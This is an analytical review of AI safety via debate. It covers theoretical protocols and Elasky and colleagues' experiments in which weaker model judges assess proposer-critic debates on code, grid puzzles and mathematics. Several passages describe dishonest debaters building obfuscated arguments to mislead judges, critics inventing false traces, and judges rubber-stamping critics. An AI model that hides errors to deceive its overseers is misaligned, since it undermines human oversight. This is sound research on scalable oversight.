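*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the work that an honest player must do. In its basic protocol, one player writes out every step of a computation, the other names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The honest player does only slightly more work than the computation itself requires, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge and players can also cross-examine copies of a debater that have not seen the earlier exchange, and these copies may contradict one another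 if the debater is lying.

A second version covers questions on which people disagree. For example, a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out because it estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the other model disputes this estimate, raters examine that study. The first model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

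Of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results, the closest to proposer-critic debate lets the first player come up with its own solution and then justify it. All of the results assume that a person could have verified the full argument step by step, and that the models can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human judgements are wrong on some questions.

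### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a full argument people can check may be too long to write, even when a version another AI system could check is short. The players can then break the problem into smaller claims and examine only one branch, as in the prime-counting game, but this gives a dishonest player a new way to mislead the judge.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. For example, a false conclusion might rest on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, with neither side able to tell which. The honest critic knows that the argument fails but has to name a step, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one and otherwise loses. Letting the critic win by saying that there must be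 an error somewhere would not solve the problem, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the second player is an estimator instead of a critic. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither player can find a fault in the other's work, the estimator wins.

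In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give every step a probability of 0.999. If the chances are independent, the probability that all the steps hold is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the conclusion does not follow. The prover does not know where the error is either, so it cannot show that any estimate is unreasonable, and the honest estimator wins without finding the error.

But the estimator can do the same to a correct argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, proving that one of them should have a probability of 1 instead of 0.999 hardly changes the result. The method therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, the prover loses even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because an honest estimator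 can still defeat false arguments, on average, with about as much computation as its opponent.

Their first version had an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in July 2026. The corrected version defines stability using each subclaim's probability on its own, rather than its probability given other subclaims.

### Why the theorems do not cover the tested debates

The two-step game resembles a debate in which the proposer offers a program and the critic may name any input. The program is correct if no input makes it fail. But the theorem requires a judge that can reliably tell whether the output is right, and the judge in the random-walk example gave full weight to a critique that misstated the correct value.

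The tested debates also lack the structure that the theorems rely on. Elasky and colleagues stop the debate after two rounds of rebuttals, and Arcadia Alignment stops it after one, even if the dispute hasn't narrowed to something the judge can check. The judge then rules on the whole answer, whereas in the theorems the judge settles one narrow point and a fixed rule uses that decision to determine a win or a loss. The theorems also describe ideal strategies, and prompted models may behave very differently.

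Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse obfuscated arguments in debates that repeatedly divide claims into subclaims. The debates tested by Elasky and colleagues do not divide claims this way, so the formal results do not carry over to them. Elasky and colleagues also write that the concern does not directly apply to their debates, but they give the wrong reason, which is that the analysis assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. The practical difficulty can still arise without such divisions. Even the strongest critic that Arcadia Alignment selected could not compute a failing input for the program with the faulty search method, although nobody had designed that program to hide its error.

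## Does a critique help a weak judge label answers correctly?

Before using a judge's verdicts as rewards, a developer needs to know how accurate they are and whether a critique improves them. Elasky and colleagues tested this with existing models, publishing results on programming and grid puzzles in May 2026 and adding mathematics in June. On programming, reading a debate clearly helped one of three open-weight judges. On the grid puzzles, it helped both judges, but these were closed models.

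### Problems, models and measurements

Elasky and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from CodeContests+, kept the 976 that didn't time out, and added the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. They needed problems that strong models often get wrong, so that the judge would have enough wrong answers to catch. They rejected ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, for example, because their models solved nearly every problem that had a reliable label. They dropped BigCodeBench because its tests were faulty.

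In each pairing, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The percentages are the share of problems each model solved alone.

| Problems | Debater | Solved alone | Judge | Solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 65.2% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B (open-weight) | 59.0% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | 52.0% |
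| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 12.5% |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 (closed) | 28.8% |

All the open-weight judges were tested on code and all the closed ones on puzzles. The gap in ability between judge and debater was also much larger for the closed judges. If closed judges gain more from debate, the reason could therefore be the task, the larger gap or the models themselves. The June results do not include the cross-family pairings that Elasky and colleagues had planned.

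Except in the Gemini consultancy run, the judge saw the same answers in every condition, so any difference in its score should come from the added text. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to estimate how much of a difference could be due to the choice of problems. They drew 976 problems at random, with replacement, from the original 976 and recalculated the difference between two conditions. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Both conditions used the same problems in each draw, so a draw with unusually easy problems did not favour either.

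### Macro-F1

When most answers are correct, a judge can get a good accuracy score by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which gives the judge one score for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then averages them. For each class, the F1 score is

2 × (answers the judge rightly put in the class) / (answers the judge put in the class + answers that belong there).

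Suppose a proposer gives 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers. The judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones, so it accepts 80 answers and rejects 20. Its scores are:

- correct answers: 2 × 65 / (80 + 70) = 0.87
- incorrect answers: 2 × 15 / (20 + 30) = 0.60

The judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, is 0.73, while its accuracy is 80%. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.41, because its F1 score on incorrect answers would be 0.

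### Results on code and grid puzzles

The table gives the macro-F1 scores for code, grid puzzles and mathematics. "Answer and critique" means debate that stops after the critic's first statement.

| Problems | Debater / judge | Judge's weights | Number | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 976 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
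| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Open | 975 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Open | 988 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Open | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Open | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
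| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 120 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Closed | 119 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

On code, Qwen3.5-35B scored 14.0 points higher after a debate than after consultancy (confidence interval 10.5 to 17.8), where a point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The other two open-weight judges showed no clear change, with differences of +1.4 points for gpt-oss-20B (−0.9 to 3.7) and −0.2 points for Qwen3-4B (−3.4 to 3.1). Their critics were hardly better than these two judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and both judges often summarised the critique instead of checking it.

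The closed judges gained 14.0 points (interval about 6 to 23) and 15.7 points (about 6 to 26). These intervals are wide because there were few puzzles. All three gains remain significant under the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make several comparisons.

The two null results don't rule out a small benefit. Elasky and colleagues calculated that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.3 points for gpt-oss-20B and 4.6 points for Qwen3-4B, so they could easily have missed a gain of one or two points. Gains as large as Qwen3.5-35B's are very unlikely for either judge.

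Other researchers have also found that debate does little to help weak AI judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found small gains or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a negative result for weaker models.

### Which mistakes a debate prevents

For every 1,000 programs, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 160 incorrect ones after consultancy and 87 after debate. It rejected about 35 correct ones in each condition. About 19% of the programs it accepted after consultancy were wrong, compared with 11% after debate. If the verdicts are used as rewards, each incorrect program the judge accepts trains the proposer to repeat a mistake.

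Elasky and colleagues describe this as the main benefit of debate. All three judges that improved showed this benefit when debate was compared with consultancy. The result was different for the closed judge Opus 4.5 when debate was compared with answer-only judging. When it saw only the answers, Opus 4.5 accepted wrong answers on 16.0% of the puzzles and rejected correct ones on 21.0%. After a debate, it accepted slightly more wrong answers (18.5%) but almost never rejected a correct one (0.8%). Its improvement over answer-only judging therefore came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

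Consultancy, in which the judge reads only the proposer's defence, explains part of this change. In that setting, Opus 4.5 rejected correct answers on 2.5% of the puzzles but accepted wrong ones on 27.7%. The proposer's explanation apparently made the rule behind a puzzle easier to see and mistaken rules more convincing. Adding a critic reversed most of the rise in wrongly accepted answers. The closed judge Gemini 3 Flash followed a similar pattern, except that it accepted fewer wrong answers after a debate (8.3%) than when it saw the answer alone (13.3%).

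The open-weight judge Qwen3-4B accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect, than it did with answer-only judging. The share of programs that it wrongly rejected fell from 13.8% to 7.5%, while the share that it wrongly accepted rose from 11.3% to 14.9%. These changes nearly cancel out in its macro-F1. A developer who looked only at total errors would see an improvement and miss that the judge was rewarding more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20B, neither share changed by more than half a percentage point.

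### Mathematics

In June, Elasky and colleagues gave the three open-weight pairings between 721 and 745 olympiad problems each. Debate scored higher than consultancy for all three judges, by 15.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B, 6.4 for gpt-oss-20B and 3.4 for Qwen3-4B. On other measures of the judge's performance, the differences are statistically significant for the first two judges but not for the third.

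Consultancy is a poor baseline here, because every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the answer alone. Qwen3.5-35B lost 10.6 points, Qwen3-4B lost 8.4 and gpt-oss-20B lost 6.8. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts by hand and found that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often than debate or answer-only judging did.

The advantage for gpt-oss-20B disappears when debate is compared with answer-only judging. It scored 0.750 with the answer alone and 0.746 after a debate. Qwen3-4B scored five points lower after a debate. Only Qwen3.5-35B improved, by 4.9 points after a full debate and 6.8 after a single critique, and Elasky and colleagues report no confidence interval for either difference. A developer who currently shows the judge only the answer would therefore have reason to add a debate for Qwen3.5-35B, but not for the other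 two judges.

The June post says that debate helped in five of eight cases and had no effect in "the other two", but its results show a clear gain over consultancy in five cases and no clear gain in three (gpt-oss-20B on code, and Qwen3-4B on both code and mathematics). Debate scores noticeably higher than answer-only judging in four cases, two with closed judges and two with the open-weight judge Qwen3.5-35B.

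The mathematics results also deserve less weight because Elasky and colleagues had found in pilot debates that their models often reached the right final answer through reasoning that made no sense. To check whether the models had simply memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and found the same thing. When the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong, a critic can correctly point out the flaw, and a judge that agrees is marked wrong.

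### Does macro-F1 favour debate?

Julian Michael, the commenter who called the free-critic design a scaffolded grader, also objected to scoring judges by macro-F1. F1 tends to be higher when a judge divides its verdicts more evenly between "correct" and "incorrect". Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so it might lower their macro-F1 even if they are no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

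Michael imagined two judges that guess at random on a set of answers, half of which are correct. One accepts 50% of them, as a judge might after a debate, and the other accepts 90%, as a judge might after consultancy. He gave their scores as 0.50 and 0.18, but 0.18 is roughly the F1 score for incorrect answers alone, and the macro-F1 would be about 0.40. His point still holds, because debate would appear about ten points better even though both judges are guessing.

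Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their paper had overlooked this problem and checked how much it mattered for Qwen3.5-35B on code. That judge accepted 79.0% of programs after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Accepting programs at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points.

They also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers it rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on average, however many answers it accepts. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 95% of correct programs after both consultancy and debate, but it rejected only about 39% of incorrect programs after consultancy, compared with about 67% after debate. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 67% after consultancy and 81% after debate.

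Elasky and colleagues cite Youden's J, the sum of the same two shares minus 1, as further support. For this judge, J rose from about 0.34 to 0.62. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is the same evidence on another scale.

Debate still beats consultancy in the same five cases when measured by balanced accuracy. The gains are 14.3 points for Qwen3.5-35B on code, 14.0 and 13.1 for the closed judges on puzzles, and 6.3 and 5.8 for Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B on mathematics. The other three differences are small, including a slight loss for Qwen3-4B on code, and their confidence intervals include zero. Qwen3.5-35B gained 7.6 points in ordinary accuracy on code, about half its gain in macro-F1, because most of the programs were correct and the judge already accepted nearly all of the correct ones.

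Michael's objection affects the size of one result. For Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1, but by only 6.3 points of balanced accuracy and 2.5 points of ordinary accuracy. In an invented example, a judge reads 80 correct and 20 incorrect answers and accepts them all, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. If it instead rejects three of the incorrect answers, macro-F1 rises to 0.58, while balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 57.5% and accuracy from 80% to 83%. Macro-F1 is very sensitive to the first few correct rejections, so it exaggerates the benefit of debate when the judge without debate accepts almost every answer.

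In the same reply, Elasky and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.5 always agreed with the consultant and gave its macro-F1 as 0.378, the score a judge would get by accepting every answer. Its measured macro-F1 was 0.615, because it did reject some wrong answers.

Their reply compares debate only with consultancy, but the paper's published error rates can also be used to calculate balanced accuracy for answer-only judging on code and puzzles. Debate scores roughly 13 to 17 points higher than answer-only judging for Qwen3.5-35B and the two closed judges. For gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, the difference is less than one point. The same judges therefore benefit from debate whichever baseline or measure is used.

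### Removing the rebuttals

The two rounds of rebuttals made little difference to the judges that gained from debate. On code, Elasky and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 96.3% of the 976 programs. The rebuttals changed 14 verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 22 from rejection to acceptance. On the puzzles, the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 99.2% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 94.1% for Opus 4.5.

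Rebuttals led Qwen3-4B to change its verdict on 132 of 988 programs, in 104 cases from rejecting the program to accepting it. These changes fixed some errors and introduced others, leaving the total almost the same. On mathematics, the same judge scored 0.625 after one critique and 0.575 after the full debate. Further argument may have harmed its performance, but Elasky and colleagues do not report whether the difference is significant.

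A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. With Qwen3.5-122B as debater and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, Elasky and colleagues estimate that each programming problem costs 1.6 cents for answer-only judging, 2.1 cents with a critique and 5.9 cents for a full debate, excluding the cost of producing the answer. For this pairing, the critique accounted for all of the improvement over answer-only judging, so the rebuttals are not worth paying for if the aim is only to label existing answers. Elasky and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to training, where a proposer may learn to answer criticism. Selecting answers by win rate is also a different test of whether rebuttals help.

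### Adding a second consultant

Elasky and colleagues tried double consultancy on code with two of the judges. If debate helped only by adding text and computation, double consultancy should have closed much of the gap.

For Qwen3.5-35B, the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, well below the 0.833 that the judge reached after a debate. The confidence interval for the change runs from −1.5 to 5.6 points. With two consultants, Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638, a statistically significant drop.

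Elasky and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. They used only one family of prompts, and with those prompts Qwen3-4B scored 0.694 after hearing a single consultant, compared with 0.741 in the main results. That difference is almost as large as the loss they attribute to the second consultant. They did not run the control for gpt-oss-20B or on the grid puzzles. The Qwen3.5-35B result is still good evidence that the critic contributes something that more advocacy does not.

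### A larger judge and a simpler prompt

How much a critique helps depends on how accurate the judge is without it. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own finished debates and consultancies on code, in place of Qwen3.5-35B. They also gave both judges the simpler prompt, which leaves out the sceptical instructions on how to check a program. All the judges in this table are open-weight.

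| What the judge read | 35B, original prompt | 35B, simpler prompt | 122B, original prompt | 122B, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Gain of full debate over consultancy | 14.0 points | 7.3 points | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |

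With the original prompt, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points with the smaller judge to 3.3 with the larger one. The two judges scored almost the same after a debate, but the larger one was much better at judging without a debate. With the simpler prompt, the larger judge's gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. A single critique still raised the larger judge's score by 4.6 or 5.7 points over seeing the answer alone, depending on the prompt, and both gains are significant.

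The simpler prompt had the same effect on the smaller judge, raising its scores by about eight points in the two conditions without a critic and hardly changing them with one. About half of debate's original 14-point gain over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made the baseline worse. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate of that gain for this judge. Debate's gain over answer-only judging is larger, at 10.1 points with the simpler prompt.

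Elasky and colleagues argue that the baseline was weak because the sceptical instructions led the smaller judge to reject correct programs. Their error rates show that this can be only part of the reason. With the original prompt, the judge wrongly rejected just 3.5% of all programs after consultancy and wrongly accepted 16.0%. If the simpler prompt had removed every false rejection and changed nothing else, macro-F1 would have risen from 0.69 to about 0.73. It rose to 0.774, so the judge must also have become better at rejecting incorrect programs. The instructions to verify carefully therefore seem to have increased both kinds of error.

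The simpler prompt had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20B, lowering its score from 0.792 to 0.723 on answers alone and from 0.787 to 0.732 after a debate, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software could not read. Debate gave it no significant gain with either prompt. A developer cannot assume that a prompt that suits one judge will suit another, and the result of comparing debate with a baseline may depend as much on the prompt as on debate.

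Anyone who can run the 122B model as a critic could also use it as the judge. With the original prompt, the 35B judge scored 0.833 after a debate in which the 122B model supplied the critique, while the 122B judge scored 0.801 on the answer alone. With the simpler prompt, the scores were 0.847 and 0.788. The smaller judge with a debate did better by three to six points, but Elasky and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and the confidence intervals overlap with the original prompt.

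Much of the improvement may come from the judge adopting the critic's opinion. The paper's error rates imply that using the critic's stance as the verdict would give a macro-F1 of about 0.86, slightly above the 35B judge's score in any condition. These results therefore do not show the judge improving on what the critic told it. A developer still could not safely skip the judge, because the judge is needed when nobody knows whether to trust the stronger model.

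Qwen3.5-122B also did better as a critic (about 0.86) than as a judge of the same answers (about 0.80). The model was the same but its instructions as a critic were different, so some of the benefit credited to debate may come from better instructions for checking code. Giving the 35B judge the critic's instructions without a critique would show how much, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

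## What the transcripts show about success and failure

On programming problems, a critique helped the open-weight judge Qwen3.5-35B but not gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B. To find out why, Elasky and colleagues had a language model read the judges' written verdicts and classify how each judge had reached its decision. They concluded that debate helps only under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The evidence for the first condition is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

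### Classifying the verdicts

Claude Opus read each transcript and filled in a questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself or relied on what the speakers said. Elasky and colleagues grouped the results into four patterns:

- verification, in which the judge does its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample
- shortcut, in which it repeats a speaker's claim, or follows the speakers' agreement, without doing that work
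- frame inheritance, in which it checks the answer against the proposer's account of the problem instead of the problem itself
- rationalisation, in which it constructs an argument for a wrong verdict

Claude reviewed every grid-puzzle debate. For programming, it reviewed about 20 problems from each of four groups, defined by whether the program was right and whether Qwen3.5-35B accepted it. It then reviewed the other two open-weight judges' debates on the same problems. About half the sampled problems are therefore ones that Qwen3.5-35B misjudged, compared with about one in eight of all its debates, so the percentages describe an unusually hard set.

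No person has checked Claude's classifications. Elasky and colleagues argue that comparisons between conditions are still reliable because a constant bias would affect both conditions equally. But the bias may not be constant, since Claude may recognise checking more easily in a long worked trace than in a short table. Claude also reviewed Opus 4.5, a judge from its own family. A written verdict may also leave out some of the judge's work, because the service that ran the gpt-oss models may have withheld some of their reasoning. Even accurate classifications would show only that checking accompanied correct verdicts, not that it caused them.

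### The critic's lead over the judge

The "critic's lead" is the critic's macro-F1 in labelling answers minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the answer. The critic's scores below are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong stances. "Verifying minus solving" is the share of answers the debater labels correctly as a critic minus the share of problems it solves alone.

| Debater / judge | Judge's weights | Verifying minus solving | Critic | Judge, answer only | Critic's lead | Gain from one critique |
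|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 15.7 | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 | +18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Open | 12.1 | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Open | 11.2 | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 28.4 | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Closed | 17.6 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 | +14.0 |

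The gain from a critique closely tracks the critic's lead over the judge. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as only slightly behind its judge, but by their counts it was about six points behind. That critic agreed with more than half of the incorrect programs it reviewed, while Qwen3.5-122B agreed with about 27%.

Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, with labelling accuracy of 76–91% and solve rates of 60–74%. Elasky and colleagues reject this gap as a predictor of whether debate helps, because the pairings that did not improve also have large gaps. But those two pairings have the smallest gaps of the five, so the five pairings alone do not settle whether the gap predicts success.

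A better reason is that the gap does not depend on the judge. It equals the share of all answers that the critic rightly rejects minus the share it wrongly rejects. For Qwen3.5-122B, this is 19.2 − 3.5 = 15.7 points. If the judge would have caught the same wrong answers unaided, the critic adds nothing. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge of the same programs, the gap stayed at 15.7 points, but the gain from one critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6, and the critic's lead fell from 19.5 points to about 5.5.

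### Checking the critic's claims

The next table shows how often each judge did its own checking, among the verdicts it got right.

| Judge | Weights | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
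| Opus 4.5 | Closed | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For gpt-oss-20B, the rate falls from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Each programming figure is based on 51 to 89 verdicts and has an error margin of 10 to 13 points, so the fall is too large to be explained by chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B received useful objections but treated them as testimony to summarise.

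The scores of gpt-oss-20B do not fit this account well. Its checking rate fell from 67% to 16% when it read a critique, but its macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.773. If it had stopped checking and followed the critic, its score should have dropped towards the critic's 0.731. It may have kept checking in reasoning that the transcript does not include.

The gpt-oss critic may also have given the judge little to check. In the one gpt-oss debate that Elasky and colleagues published in full, the critic's first statement is just "DISAGREE," with no reasons, whereas Qwen3.5-122B and Opus 4.6 wrote pages of analysis. If other gpt-oss debates look the same, the 16% is weak evidence of how the judge responds to an argument.

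The effects of the critic's lead and the judge's checking are also hard to separate, because the two always occur together. The judge checks in the three pairings where the critic is clearly ahead, and checks much less in the two where the critic has no useful lead. The critic's lead alone accounts for all five results, so showing that checking matters separately would take a pairing such as a strong critic with a judge that rarely checks. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not a general law.

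Checking does not always improve a verdict. On a problem called "Two Teams", both debaters correctly endorsed a program, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it, claiming that index −1 would overwrite the last element of a list. The line just before the one it cited rules out that case. Across all the judges, 67–100% of wrongful rejections involved similarly elaborate but mistaken arguments. Wrongful acceptances usually came from too little checking. gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B took shortcuts in 92–100% of their wrongful acceptances on code, and the closed judges adopted the proposer's rule in 89–100% of theirs on the puzzles.

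### Signs of copying

In June, the group compared how well the open-weight judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The group reported recall, which normally means the share of answers in a class that the judge labels correctly, but did not say which class.

| Judge (all open-weight) | Recall when critic is right | Recall when critic is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 | −0.41 |
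| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 | −0.25 |

The group concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior labels, and that the judge is probably "rubber stamping" them. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that judges gain because they check. Qwen3.5-35B has the highest checking rate of the three and also the largest drop when the critic is wrong. Some of what Claude counted as checking may have been a judge reasoning toward the critic's conclusion.

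However, the figures do not prove that the judge copies the critic. A judge that always did so would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, but Qwen3.5-35B still did fairly well when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are also likely to be harder, so the judge might do worse on them even without reading a critique. The group warns that this difference in difficulty makes the rows hard to compare, but it also affects the comparison within each row. Comparing the judge's answer-only accuracy on problems where the critic was right with its accuracy on those where the critic was wrong would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

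### A debate that worked

Elasky and colleagues published two successful debates in full. In the "Construct a tree" debate described earlier, Qwen3.5-35B rejected an incorrect program that the critic had endorsed. The other debate, about a grid puzzle, had a closed model, Opus 4.5, as its judge.

Every output in this puzzle is a 20 × 20 grid with a winding pattern and the smaller input grid somewhere inside it. The proposer, Opus 4.6, placed the 10 × 10 test input in both the top-left and bottom-right corners of its answer. It got 165 of the 400 cells wrong.

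The critic, also Opus 4.6, noticed the repetition. It saw that in the one training example with an input of the same size, the bottom-right corner does not repeat the input. It then dropped the objection because another example has its input in the bottom-right corner, and because it could not say what the cells should contain instead. It agreed with the answer and defended it in both rounds.

Opus 4.5 rejected the answer, pointing out that each training output contains its input exactly once, while the proposed grid contains it twice. The same judge had accepted the answer after consultancy, when it described the repeated input as part of the pattern.

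In their summary of this debate, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with the rule that the input appears only once. In the full transcript, the critic never states that rule, and the judge works it out. A judge that copied the critic's stance would have been wrong in both this debate and the tree debate. In both, the judge's verdict depended on a doubt that the critic had raised and abandoned, so the critic's visible reasoning was more useful than its stance. Elasky and colleagues chose these debates as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

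### A debate that failed

In the failed debate, the judge is the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B and the problem is called "Blocked Points". Given a number n, a program must find the smallest number of points to block on a grid of whole-number coordinates so that no path of horizontal and vertical unit steps leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away. The problem statement includes the answers 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3.

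The proposer, gpt-oss-120B, rounded n up to the nearest power of two and multiplied by 4. This formula fits all three examples but fails for n = 4, where the program prints 16 and the correct answer is 20. A ring of 16 blocked points through (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 4) and their mirror images leaves (3, 2) and (2, 3) outside, although both are within distance 4 of the origin. Enclosing these points and their mirror images takes one more blocked point in each quarter of the ring.

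The critic correctly said that the program was wrong but gave only false reasons. It claimed that the program multiplies n by 4 and so prints 12 for n = 3, when it prints 16. After the proposer explained the code, the critic repeated the claim and added that the program prints 0 for n = 0, but the program has a line that handles this case and correctly prints 1. The critic even accepted the proposer's faulty formula as the right answer.

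The judge traced the program on five inputs, found that the critic had misread it, and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. For n = 10, the judge listed the expected output as 64, which comes from the proposer's formula, but the correct answer is 56.

This debate illustrates a weak critic more than a careless judge, although Elasky and colleagues present it as typical of judges that summarise instead of checking. They say in their summary that the code has no special line for n = 0, that the critic's counterexample was correct and that the judge ignored it. The full transcript shows that the code does have such a line, that the counterexample was wrong and that the judge traced n = 0. The judge was right to reject the critic's claims, but it mistakenly tested the program against the proposer's formula instead of the problem. It would have had a much better chance of reaching the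 right verdict if the critic had named n = 4.

This error also matters for the verification rates, because they come from the same review by Claude as the paraphrases in the paper's summaries. At least some of the review's classifications may rest on a misreading of the transcript.

### What the judge adds to the critic's verdict

Qwen3.5-35B did no better after a debate than its critic's stance alone would have. Both closed judges also scored within about three points of their critics.

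The judge contributes more when the critic is unreliable. The gpt-oss critic was right 79.8% of the time, while the gpt-oss-20B judge was right 83.1% of the time after a full debate. The judge was already right 83.3% of the time when it saw only the answer, so its labels were more accurate than the critic's here, but the debate didn't improve them.

The judge's ability to disagree with the critic would matter even more in training. In these experiments the critic tried to be accurate, and most of its mistakes were errors it missed. It wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 10.7% of programs and at most 1.7% of puzzle answers. If training taught the critic to attack everything, a judge that copied it would reject all of Qwen3.5-122B's programs, including the 74% that are correct.

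Invented objections are a particular risk on code, where a false trace can look convincing. On the problem "The Tournament", Qwen3.5-122B, as critic, rejected a correct program because the critic's trace left out a line that lowers a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. A judge can catch this error only by following the code itself.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both the critic's lead and the judge's habit of checking before using debate on a new kind of task. Measuring the critic's lead requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong. Developers can obtain one for code, but for research plans they would first need reliable expert judgements, which debate is supposed to replace.

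### Critics and judges from one family

Using a critic and a judge from the same model family may help because, as one commenter on the group's work suggested, a weaker model may follow a related model's arguments more easily. But the two models may also share blind spots.

A similar problem arises earlier in the debate because the proposer and critic were the same model. When critics endorsed a wrong answer, Claude found that they had adopted the proposer's view of the problem in 85–100% of the reviewed cases. A model that cannot question its own reading of a problem would do this, but a critic from another family might also be persuaded by a confident explanation. The transcripts include no such critic for comparison, so they don't show which cause was responsible.

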